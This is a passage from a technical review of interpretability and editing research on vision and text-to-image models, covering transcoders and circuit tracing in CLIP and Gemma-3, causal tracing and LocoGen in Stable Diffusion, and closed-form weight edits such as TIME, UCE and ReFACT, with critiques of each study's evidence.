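In April 2026, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replaced the MLPs themselves. For layer $i$ with MLP input $x_i$, a cross-layer transcoder computes sparse features $z_i$ and uses the features of all layers up to $j$ to reconstruct the output of MLP $j$:

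$$z_i = \phi(x_i E_i), \qquad \hat{y}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} z_i\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i\to j} .$$

The function $\phi$ enforces sparsity. Two of the three tested versions keep 128 features per token, out of $16 \times 768 = 12{,}288$ per layer. The third learns an activation threshold for each feature. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers. A 12-layer model needs 78 decoder matrices, one for each pair of source and target layers. Together with the encoders, these contain about 850 million weights, roughly ten times as many as the image encoder under study.

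Chatzoudis and colleagues trained these transcoders on two CLIP models and three datasets. The transcoders explained 85% to 95% of the variance ($R^2$), averaged over layers. In ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, the best version explained at least 96% in the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9, where the other versions explained 80% to 84%. ViT-B/16 was easier to reconstruct than ViT-B/32, possibly because each of its smaller patches contains less information.

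Each reconstruction looks good on its own, but errors accumulate when several replacements run in sequence, because later layers receive input that earlier replacements have distorted. The table gives ViT-B/32's accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with the version that keeps the 128 largest positive features.

| MLPs replaced | On the CLS token only | On all tokens |
|---|---|---|
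| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | 80.9% | 68.9% |

Ordinary transcoders, which read and write at a single layer, reached 70.1% accuracy with all 12 MLPs replaced on all tokens, slightly better than the cross-layer version. Since the cross-layer version brings no gain in accuracy here, the reason to use it is the extra information it gives about depth. ViT-B/16 lost less accuracy, falling from 84.3% to 80.9%.

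The good results at the top of the table and in the CLS column are weaker evidence than they seem. CLIP discards its patch tokens after the last block, so replacing the last MLP on patches can't affect the output. The MLPs may also matter little on the CLS token, since Gandelsman and colleagues found that replacing their direct contributions with averages hardly lowered CLIP's accuracy. The results lack a comparison with a crude replacement on the CLS token, such as the average MLP output.

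To measure each layer's role, Chatzoudis and colleagues projected its contribution $c_{i\to j} = z_iW_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i\to j}$ onto the full reconstruction:

$$\frac{\langle c_{i\to j},\,\hat{y}_j\rangle}{\lVert \hat{y}_j\rVert^2} .$$

For each target layer, the scores add up to 1, and a layer whose contribution opposes the total has a negative score. For patch tokens, features from an MLP's own layer received most of the credit for its output. For the CLS token, the credit was spread across many layers, and several early layers scored at least as high as the target layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the CLS token gathers information throughout the network, whereas patch computations are mostly local.

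A second explanation is that early features help reproduce a part of the output that is the same for every image. The published equation has no constant term, so some of the features have to supply that part. Subtracting the average output before computing the scores would help distinguish the two explanations.

One intervention test, on the last layer of ViT-B/32, supported the scores. On ImageNet-100, removing the contribution of the highest-scoring source layer lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top 4 of 12 layers left it at 80.6%. On the other datasets, the two interventions gave nearly the same accuracy. On CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy was 61.3% with every layer, 59.7% without the top one and 60.0% with only the top four. A control with randomly chosen layers would help here too. These experiments also score whole layers, so they don't show how one visual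 concept is built from others.

### Circuits for abstract concepts

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) traces circuits for individual concepts. CLIP can match an icon of a burning red face to the word "angry", even though no picture shows anger directly. Ding, Ma and colleagues proposed that concrete features such as fire serve as intermediate steps. "Metonymic" refers to using one thing to stand for a related one. They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract words and traced circuits for 3,000 of the icons in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32.

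Their transcoders keep 1,024 of 49,152 features active. That's a small share of the dictionary but more than the 768 numbers in the vector being described, so the representation isn't very sparse. The high limit probably helps accuracy. Replacing all 12 MLPs lowered accuracy only from 74.3% to 72.9%, a much smaller loss than Chatzoudis and colleagues had with 128 active features, although the dictionaries and images also differ.

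Ding and colleagues average activations over patches, keep only positive edges and trace them back from the word's score. They then pass credit backwards, with a quantity they call MassFlow:

$$\mathrm{MF}(s) = \sum_{t} \frac{A_{s\to t}}{\sum_{s'} A_{s'\to t}}\;\mathrm{MF}(t), \qquad \mathrm{MF}(\text{word}) = 1 .$$

For example, if a "flame" feature contributes 3 to the score for "angry" and a "red" feature contributes 1, flame gets 0.75 and red gets 0.25. If red is also the only input to flame, red receives flame's 0.75 as well, for a total of 1.

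The average circuit had 162 features. Features for colours and simple shapes carried most of the flow throughout, while the share from features for objects, abstract ideas and text grew with depth. In one path, a "snowflake, white" feature led to "merry". For icons that consisted mainly of the written word, the path often ran from visual strokes to features for text instead. This shift to text was much weaker in DINOv2.

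The edges don't account for attention. In the paper's derivation, the gradient reduces to the decoder-encoder dot product, with no Jacobian for attention. Yet information about a flame on some patch has to pass through attention to the CLS token before it can affect the word's score. Dropping negative edges also hides features that lower a word's score.

The labels may make the paths look tidier than they are. GPT-5-nano listed what each icon shows, and Ding and colleagues matched features to the listed concepts by correlation. When tracing an icon, they blocked labels for anything absent from it. A feature that responds to both red things and circles is thus labeled "red" when the icon has no circle, which hides its other meaning.

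Among the high-flow links on which a majority of human annotators agreed, 74.6% had a recognisable relation to the target word, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs. These judgements support the labels but don't show that CLIP uses the relation.

Ding and colleagues tested that by adding random noise to the features on the highest-flow paths. At a fairly high noise level, disturbing half the flow cut the probability of the correct word to about a seventh. The same noise on randomly chosen features had a far smaller effect. The circuit wasn't sufficient alone, but adding 3% to 4% of the strongly active features outside it nearly restored the word's score.

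This is good evidence that the selected features matter for the prediction, but weaker evidence for the proposed role of concrete concepts, because the noise affects every feature on a path, whatever its label. A more specific test would be to disable only the fire feature and see whether this weakens the prediction of "angry" more than predictions of words unrelated to fire.

### Circuit tracing in vision-language models

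Because vision-language models contain a language model, researchers can use circuit tracing on them in nearly its original form. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Google's Gemma-3-4B. The model's image encoder divides a picture into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 image tokens. Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLPs, each with 48 features active per token. They used the edge formula with the Jacobian, kept token positions separate and added error nodes.

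Keeping this detail takes a lot of time. One graph for a simple question takes 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, and collecting examples to interpret about 1,000 of its features takes another 20 hours. People then group the features by hand, including many near-duplicates. The graph also starts at the image tokens, so it leaves out the image encoder's computation.

Yang and colleagues tested one of their graphs by giving the model a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet". They suppressed visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated features found in a similar graph for Earth. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth. They ran this test on the replacement model, so it would be more convincing if the same intervention also worked in the original model.

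The other detailed graphs, which cover a sea otter, an addition problem shown as a picture, and a hand with six fingers, are supported only by people's interpretation of them. Gemma said that the hand had five fingers. The graph connected the image tokens to visual features for hands and the number five, then to the answer "5". Yang and colleagues found no feature for six. They suspect that the image encoder failed to convey the extra finger or that the language model ignored it. The graph doesn't include the encoder, so it can't show which happened. For the addition problem, they found it hard to tell features that carry out the calculation from features that only represent its result.

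*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis et al., 2026) compared transcoders with SAEs on the same model. The researchers used each method to rank image patches by how important they seemed for a word in a caption, then removed the top-ranked patches. In the paper's examples, removing the patches ranked highest using transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing those ranked highest using SAEs. This tests which patches matter to the word, but not the paths through the model from the patches to the word.

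A control experiment paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated pictures. Removing the top-ranked patches had almost no effect on the answer, but this would be true however badly the patches were ranked, since the answer doesn't depend on the picture. A more informative result is that the graphs showed very few connections between the image and the answer.

Damianos and colleagues also asked whether graphs look different when the model hallucinates. They used 150 of Gemma's answers to questions about images; GPT-5 had labelled 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct. For each graph they measured the average length of its paths, how many layers and token positions the paths crossed, and how concentrated the activity was in a few features. The differences were small. Paths covered an average of 64.5 tokens in hallucinated answers and 69.6 in correct ones, and the most active feature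 had 5.3% of the total activation in hallucinated answers and 5.0% in correct ones.

A simple classifier using these measures had an AUC of 0.68, so it would rank a hallucinated answer above a correct one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody changed the graphs to see whether the hallucinations stopped, so this result is only a correlation. The distance measure may partly reflect the length of the question or the answer, which a classifier could use without any circuit tracing.

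## Causal tracing in text-to-image models

To apply causal tracing to GPT-style language models, researchers add noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then restore internal states to find which ones bring back the answer "Seattle". Meng and colleagues found that restoring early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject had large effects.

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao et al., 2023) adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a U-Net and a CLIP text encoder.

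### Corrupting a caption and scoring a picture

For the caption "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", the procedure is:

1. Generate a picture normally and save the activations.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh" and generate again. The new picture no longer follows the caption's style.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one layer's activation with the saved one. For a U-Net layer, do this at every denoising step. The text encoder processes the caption only once, so one replacement is enough there.
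4. Measure how well the resulting picture matches the original caption.

Each denoising step makes one noise prediction with the caption and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t, c, t) + \alpha\,\bigl(\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)\bigr),$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy compressed image, $c$ the caption's embedding and $\alpha$ the strength of the exaggeration. When tracing the U-Net, Basu and colleagues keep the restored layer in place for both predictions.

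The measure of recovery is CLIP-Score, the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the caption. A layer $a$ has the indirect effect

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a) = \bigl|\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_{\mathrm{restored}}(a),\, c) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_{\mathrm{corrupt}},\, c)\,\bigr| .$$

The corrupted picture is the same for every layer, so the researchers compare layers by the first score alone. To set a cutoff for recovery, people looked at pictures for ten prompts per attribute and marked the layers that restored the caption's content. The cutoff is the lowest average score among the layers that did so for all ten prompts.

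CLIP-Score is a rougher measure than the probability of "Seattle" because it compares the picture with the whole caption. A picture gets some credit for the airplane even if the style is wrong.

Basu and colleagues wrote captions for four attributes:

| Attribute | How they built the captions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Object | an everyday object in one of 7 locations | 168 |
| Style | one of 80 objects in one of 7 artistic styles | 560 |
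| Colour | one of 80 objects in one of 7 colours | 560 |
| Action | one of 14 animals eating, running, sitting or sprinting | 56 |

They also tried viewpoint and number of objects, but Stable Diffusion often gets these wrong even without corruption, which leaves nothing to restore.

### Many U-Net layers, one text-encoder state

Many of the U-Net's 70 layers could restore an attribute on their own. These layers were spread throughout the network but were most concentrated in the second half, which enlarges the image representation again. Different layers restored different attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, and a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. Basu and colleagues conclude that the U-Net, unlike a language model, stores visual knowledge in many places.

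The researchers were surprised that most cross-attention layers had little effect, because the caption enters the U-Net through these layers. One likely reason is that restoring a single cross-attention layer leaves the other fifteen still receiving the noisy caption.

A layer that passes this test may not store any knowledge. The first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so within one denoising step it processes the half-finished picture without access to the caption. In the clean run, that picture may already look like a Van Gogh. Restoring the layer at every step passes parts of the picture to the corrupted run, which could be enough to bring back the style.

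Another of the paper's experiments fits this explanation. The researchers restored one residual layer (a convolutional part of the U-Net) and replaced the entire caption embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after it. The right object still came back. The restored layer's activations seem to carry enough of the picture that later layers don't need the caption.

The text encoder gave a much simpler result. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP, but the picture was restored by only one state, the output of the first self-attention layer (self-attn-0) at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in this example). This held for all four attributes. The position makes sense because each token in CLIP's text encoder attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last subject token is the first that can draw on the full name. The layer differs from the result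 in GPT models, where the important states were MLPs further into the network.

### The 2024 retest

Whether a model has this single state depends on its text encoder. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer models. They found the single text-encoder state in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not in SD-XL or DeepFloyd. SD-XL combines two CLIP-type encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, a text encoder in which every token can attend to every other.

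Basu and colleagues suggest that the single state appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder alone. That fits all the models they tried, but they tried few kinds of encoder. In SD-XL, the second encoder may also still pass on the corrupted name when a researcher restores a state in the first.

The U-Nets also differed between models. Knowledge was spread densely through those of the Stable Diffusion models, but only about 5% of SD-XL's layers could restore an attribute, and DeepFloyd had no strong causal layer. The paper describes this as a failure of causal tracing on recent models. That seems a little harsh for SD-XL, since 5% is a narrower location than tracing found in the older models. However, the researchers wanted places they could edit with a formula, and many of the layers that tracing finds contain non-linear steps that prevent this.

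### LocoGen

Their alternative, LocoGen, leaves activations alone and changes the caption that a few cross-attention layers receive. Suppose most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and two receive "a painting". If the picture loses its style, those two layers control how the style gets from the caption into the image. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a window of $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers out of $M$.
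2. Generate pictures with the altered caption in the window and the original caption everywhere else.
3. Compute the average CLIP-Score. For styles and objects, a low score against the original caption means that the attribute is gone. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, a high score against the updated caption means that the new fact has replaced the old one.
4. Move the window along, try all $M-m+1$ positions, and keep the best.
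5. Use the smallest $m$ whose best window passes a set threshold.

LocoGen considers only adjacent layers, which keeps the search short. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, and only 15 of the 120 possible pairs are adjacent. But this means the method can't find two important layers that are far apart.

| Model | Window size | Style starts at layer | Objects start at layer | Facts start at layer |
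|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 3 to 5 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 3 | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | varies by prompt | 12 (US president), 6 (British monarch) |

A window of three layers is about 4% of SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers. In DeepFloyd, the layers that control style vary with the prompt.

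OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney (another image generator), has the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture matters more than training data, but OpenJourney may have inherited the locations along with the weights. Finding the same locations in two models with the same architecture, trained separately from scratch, would be better evidence.

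Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the altered caption, rating them on a scale of 1 to 5. The paper reports that 92.58% of the ratings confirmed a change, counting every rating above 1. Ratings of 4 or 5 were much less common for style (37.5%) than for objects (62%) and facts (87%). LocoGen's windows clearly affect the picture but often remove only part of a style.

The LocoGen results are compatible with the tracing results, even though tracing found little in the cross-attention layers. Tracing tests whether restoring one layer is enough to bring an attribute back, while LocoGen tests whether the attribute survives when a few layers receive the wrong caption, and a layer can be necessary without being sufficient. LocoGen also shows where the caption's information enters the image, which may not be where the model stores what a Van Gogh looks like.

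### Diffusion transformers

In a diffusion transformer, researchers usually localise knowledge to whole blocks. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied three models: PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX. They didn't use causal tracing. Their method measures how much each word of the caption adds to the image tokens through attention. For text token $j$ and image token $i$, the contribution is

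$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Bigl\lVert \sum_{h} \mathrm{attn}^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j W^h_o \Bigr\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is head $h$'s attention weight and $v^h_j W^h_o$ is what the head copies from the word. Gandelsman and colleagues split CLIP's image embedding into similar terms, but here only the length of the vector counts. Zarei and colleagues average it over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, and rank the blocks.

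A long vector may have little effect on the image, so the researchers check the ranking with a caption swap like LocoGen's. They give the top $K$ blocks a neutral caption, such as "a character walking through a desert", and the rest "the Batman walking through a desert". Because FLUX updates its text representation from block to block, they run the model on both captions and copy the text activations from the neutral caption into the top $K$ blocks.

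The prompts covered 1,108 artists and smaller sets of celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. In SANA, a few blocks accounted for most of the effect, while in PixArt-α it was spread across more blocks. In FLUX, the result depended on the category. Swapping the caption in 2 of the 57 blocks made copyrighted characters noticeably weaker in the images, but animals were much harder to remove.

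The number of blocks needed also varied by artist. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, four were enough for about 80% of artists, but Van Gogh needed around 12. Zarei and colleagues suggest that detailed, textured styles need more blocks than abstract ones. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from asking GPT-4o whether there was a pattern in the grouped lists of artists.

They also compared their ranking with a brute-force search over every run of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.081, and the six top-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.070. The ranking is about 28 times faster, which is worth the smaller effect. But the top-ranked blocks could come from anywhere in the network and still had less effect than the best adjacent run, so the size of a word's contribution is an imperfect guide to its effect.

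Knowledge is therefore not consistently more or less concentrated in diffusion transformers than in U-Nets. Knowledge of copyrighted characters was localized to about 4% of the blocks in FLUX, similar to the 4% of cross-attention layers for style in SD-XL. Knowledge of Van Gogh was localized to about 43% of the blocks in PixArt-α, compared with 2 of 16 cross-attention layers (12.5%) in Stable Diffusion 1.5. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the studies measured success differently and a transformer block contains more than one layer. Concentration appears to vary more between individual models than between the two designs.

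The attributes that each block affects may also differ between models. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) weakened part of the signal in one block at a time and found that the attributes that changed depended on the block, but the pattern differed between FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing the output of block 18 in FLUX.1 erased attributes such as curly hair, a facial expression or the season, and that later blocks didn't restore them. Block 18 is therefore necessary for these attributes, though other blocks may be as well.

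The text side of these models can also have a best layer for generating images. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) generated pictures from text activations taken at different depths of FLUX.2 Klein. One request was to add a traffic cone to a parking garage. Activations from the eighth block produced a picture with the cone and garage both fully visible, but with activations from later layers, the background was no longer a parking garage.

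### Does a location predict where an edit works?

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes localisation as a standard first step in editing a model. Researchers usually assume that they should edit a fact where the model stores it, but the survey warns that a transformer may hold the same information in many components.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could complete correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing, then edited different layers to insert a false answer. Their main editing method was ROME, which changes one MLP matrix. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding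 the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's success scores averaged over 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there wasn't much variation left for tracing to explain. However, the result also held for other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, where tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. Tracing did best when the task closely resembled it, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the target. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

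They also doubt the reverse inference, that a successful edit confirms a location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) raises that question in its title.

Basu and colleagues applied their closed-form edit, DiffQuickFix, to each of the 12 self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. It removed styles and objects and updated facts at layer 0, the layer that tracing had identified, but did nothing useful at layers 1 to 11. In GPT-J, the choice of layer also mattered, but tracing did not predict which layer would suit a particular fact. The Stable Diffusion result doesn't contradict that finding, because tracing gave the same location for every concept, so the experiment only compares layers. The edit may work at layer 0 simply because every later layer builds on it.

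The U-Net results look more like those from GPT-J. Tracing found little in most of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, and the 2023 paper concluded that targeted edits to the U-Net would be difficult. A year later, Basu and colleagues used LocoGen to choose a few of the layers where tracing had found little, then edited them with a closed-form method called LocoEdit. The edits removed styles, changed objects and updated facts in four models.

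LocoGen probably predicts edits better because its test closely resembles the edit. The test swaps the caption so that a few layers process "a painting" instead of "Van Gogh", and LocoEdit changes the weights of those layers so that they permanently treat "Van Gogh" roughly like "a painting". The prediction still failed on DeepFloyd, where LocoGen found layers that controlled each prompt but editing them produced meaningless pictures. The researchers blame the T5 encoder, which spreads information about the subject over several tokens, while LocoEdit changes only how the layers treat the last one.

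Some methods choose layers by decoding concepts from them instead of intervening on them. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) trains classifiers to find the layers most sensitive to a concept, then steers or fine-tunes only those layers. But Lepori and colleagues found that a concept can be readable in layers that no longer affect the output, so steering the selected layers is needed to check the classifiers.

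For diffusion transformers, the evidence comes from fine-tuning. Zarei and colleagues removed artists' styles from PixArt-α by training only the 5 blocks they had ranked highest. This worked about as well as training all 28, did less damage to other concepts and used about 30% less memory. Training 9 selected blocks also beat full training at teaching the model a new subject from a few photographs. But full training was the only comparison, and five randomly chosen blocks might have done nearly as well, because training fewer weights may do less damage wherever those weights are.

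## Editing a text-to-image model with a closed-form formula

A closed-form edit changes how a model responds to particular words by computing new values for one or more weight matrices. It needs no training images, and the simplest version takes less than a second. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced the approach for image generators with a method called TIME. Stable Diffusion draws red roses unless the caption names another colour. TIME changes the weights so that the model responds to "a pack of roses" as it used to respond to "a pack of blue roses". The model then draws blue roses for other captions too, such as "a field of roses", but still draws red poppies.

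### Why keys and values

TIME edits the cross-attention layers, through which the caption enters the denoising network. Each layer multiplies each caption token's embedding $c$ by two matrices to get a key $W_K c$ and a value $W_V c$. The key determines which parts of the image use the token, and the value is what those parts receive.

The key and value matrices are linear maps, so a least-squares problem for either one can be solved exactly with a formula. Their only input is the caption's embedding, which is the same at every denoising step and for every picture generated from that caption, so one change to a matrix applies throughout generation. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the key and value matrices of all 16 cross-attention layers make up only 2.2% of the diffusion model's weights.

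To set the targets, TIME pairs each token of the source caption with the same token in the destination caption. After the edit, "roses" in the source caption should produce the key and value that it produces in "a pack of blue roses". TIME ignores "blue" because it has no match in the source caption, but "roses" comes after "blue" in the destination caption, so the text encoder has already mixed the colour into the embedding of "roses".

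### Deriving the formula

Let $W_0$ be the old matrix and $W$ the new one. Each edited embedding $c_i$ in a set $E$ has a target output $v_i^*$, and each embedding $c_j$ in a set $P$ should keep its old output. The new matrix minimises

$$L(W) = \sum_{i\in E}\lVert W c_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W - W_0\rVert_F^2 .$$

The last term adds up the squared changes to all the weights. Least squares with a penalty of this kind is known as ridge regression. Setting the derivative to zero gives

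$$\sum_{i\in E}(W c_i - v_i^*)c_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P}(W-W_0)c_jc_j^\top + \lambda(W-W_0) = 0 ,$$

and collecting the terms in $W$ on one side gives

$$W = \Bigl(\sum_{i\in E} v_i^* c_i^\top + W_0\Bigl[\sum_{j\in P} c_jc_j^\top + \lambda I\Bigr]\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{i\in E} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P} c_jc_j^\top + \lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists when $\lambda > 0$, and the solution is the unique minimum. TIME uses this formula without the preserved set $P$. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) added $P$ in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. They also showed that if $P$ covers most of the concepts the text-to-image model has learned, the formula becomes that of MEMIT, a method for editing many facts at once in a language model.

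### A worked example

Suppose $W_0$ is the 2×2 identity matrix, so every text vector is its own output. The edit should send $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. For a single edit without preserved vectors, the formula simplifies, and any text vector $x$ gets the output

$$W x = W_0 x + \frac{c\cdot x}{\lambda + \lVert c\rVert^2}\,(v^* - W_0 c).$$

Every text vector therefore shifts in the same direction, in proportion to its overlap with the edited one. The edited vector moves $1/1.1$, or 91%, of the way to its target. The vector $(0.8, 0.6)$, which represents a related concept, has an overlap of 0.8, so it shifts 80% as far even though the edit did not target it.

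| Text vector | Before | Edit alone | Edit with $(0.8, 0.6)$ preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, edited | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.09, 0.91)$ | $(0.19, 0.81)$ |
| $(0.8, 0.6)$, related | $(0.8, 0.6)$ | $(0.07, 1.33)$ | $(0.66, 0.74)$ |
| $(0, 1)$, no overlap | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0.84, 0.16)$ |

Preserving the related vector restores most of its original output and weakens the edit a little. However, the vector $(0,1)$, which the edit alone left untouched, now gives nearly the opposite output. A 2×2 matrix is fully determined by its outputs for two independent vectors, so keeping the output for $(0.8, 0.6)$ fixed while changing the output for $(1, 0)$ also changes the output for $(0, 1)$. Caption embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, which allows much more freedom, but preserving one concept can still distort others that aren't on the preservation list.

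### Five methods

TIME and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) change all the cross-attention layers. LocoEdit, by Basu and colleagues, changes only the few layers they had identified with their caption-swapping test. Their earlier method, DiffQuickFix, edits the text encoder instead. It applies the ridge formula to the output matrix of the first self-attention layer, so that "Van Gogh", for example, produces what "painting" used to produce.

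Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, also edited the text encoder, but in an MLP and with a different formula. To make "the President of the United States" produce pictures of Joe Biden, ReFACT first uses gradient descent to look for an MLP output $v^*$ that brings the caption's embedding close to that of "Joe Biden" and moves it away from "Donald Trump" and from unrelated captions such as "a cat". It then writes $v^*$ into the MLP's second matrix:

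$$\hat W = W_0 + \frac{(v^* - W_0 k^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*} .$$

Here $k^*$ is the matrix's input at the last token of the subject, averaged over several captions, and $C$ summarises the matrix's inputs on Wikipedia text. The formula gives $\hat W k^* = v^*$ exactly, and $C$ serves as a very large preserved set. ReFACT is only partly closed-form because it has to search for $v^*$.

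| Method | What it edits | Speed | Measured success | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | Keys and values in every cross-attention layer | 0.4 seconds | Edit appears for 69% of pictures from related captions | Unrelated captions unaffected in 68% of pictures, against 90% before |
| UCE | The same matrices | Under a minute | Erased objects recognisable in 2.6% of pictures, against 78% before | Image quality collapses by 500 erased artists |
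| ReFACT | One MLP matrix in the text encoder | Gradient search, then one formula | Edit appears for 87% to 88% of pictures from related captions | Can change a person's whole face along with one feature |
| DiffQuickFix | One attention matrix in the text encoder | Under a second | CLIP-Score for updated facts rises from 0.22 to 0.29 | Small drop in fit to ordinary captions |
| LocoEdit | Keys and values in two to five cross-attention layers | Search for the layers, then one formula per matrix | About equal to fine-tuning on styles, slightly worse on objects | Smaller drop than DiffQuickFix |

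The success figures can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different tests, though TIME and ReFACT share one. For that test, Orgad and colleagues built a dataset of 147 edits, such as changing "a dog" to "a green dog". Each edit comes with five related captions whose images should change ("a puppy") and five neighbouring captions whose images shouldn't ("a cat"). CLIP classifies each image as closer to the old description or the new one.

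Before testing, the researchers removed 43 of the 147 edits because Stable Diffusion often failed to draw the result even when the caption explicitly asked for it. This is fair because the method can only redirect words to things the model already draws, but it makes the scores higher than a user should expect in practice. Among the remaining edits, TIME still did better where the unedited model followed the explicit caption better (a correlation of 0.73).

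Arad and colleagues ran both methods on this dataset. ReFACT changed 88% of pictures from related captions and left 79% of pictures from neighbouring captions unaffected, compared with 64% and 76% for TIME. The gap was much larger on their own dataset, which covers people's roles and the look of objects. ReFACT scored 87% on related captions and 95% on neighbouring ones, compared with 43% and 75% for TIME. However, TIME was designed for edits that can be written as two captions with shared words. It had to be adapted for this dataset because many of the edits, such as making "the Prince of Wales" mean Prince William, can't be written that way.

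TIME's scores also depend on the judge. Orgad and colleagues reported 69% on related captions and 68% on neighbouring ones, while Arad and colleagues measured 64% and 76% on the same dataset. Arad and colleagues used a larger CLIP model as the judge, which probably explains at least part of the difference. ReFACT's three-point lead on neighbouring captions is smaller than the eight-point difference between the two TIME scores on those captions.

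The two text-encoder methods also help show whether the location found by causal tracing matters for editing. DiffQuickFix failed at every layer after the first, which Basu and colleagues took as a sign that tracing had found the right place. But ReFACT worked well in the MLPs of layers 7 and 9, which Arad and colleagues chose by trying layers on validation data. The later layers can evidently be edited, so DiffQuickFix's failures there must be due at least partly to the matrix it changes or its target.

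### Damage to related concepts

The worked example suggests that an edit should spread mostly to concepts with similar embeddings, and TIME's experiments on gender bias show something like this. Orgad and colleagues used it to make pictures of different professions show men and women equally often. They measured bias as

$$\Delta = \frac{|F - 50|}{50},$$

where $F$ is the percentage of pictures showing women, so that 0 means an even split and 1 means all one gender. When they edited "developer" to produce more women, "CEO" produced more women as well. Professions with the same stereotypical gender affected each other more strongly than the rest.

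Editing each profession in its own copy of the model, with its own penalty $\lambda$, lowered the average bias from 0.57 to 0.28. Editing them all in one model, with a single $\lambda$, lowered it only to 0.48. The separate edits needed values of $\lambda$ ranging from 0.01 for housekeepers to a million for clerks, and some still left the gender ratio unbalanced. The share of women went from 85% to 35% for teachers, and only from 100% to 92% for nurses.

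A stronger penalty doesn't remove the trade-off. On a small validation set, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000 improved the score on neighbouring captions from 65% to 75% but cut the score on related captions from 68% to 33%. The penalty limits changes in all directions equally, so it suppresses the edit both for a cat, which shouldn't turn green, and for a puppy, which should turn green along with the dog.

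UCE's preserved set lets the researcher make that distinction by hand. For professions, Gandikota and colleagues also edited in rounds. In each round, they generated pictures, adjusted each profession's target according to the remaining imbalance, and moved professions that were close to even into the preserved set. Across the professions they tested, average bias fell from 0.67 to 0.22. TIME reached 0.44, or 0.31 with a preserved set added, so both the preserved set and the repeated adjustment seem to help. Some professions still got worse. Bias for "counselor" rose from an almost balanced 0.06 to 0.40.

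A word that produces an even gender split on its own can produce a skewed one in a phrase. In the unedited model, 50% of the images for "person" showed men, compared with 88% for "successful person". Editing the names of professions doesn't remove biases like this one.

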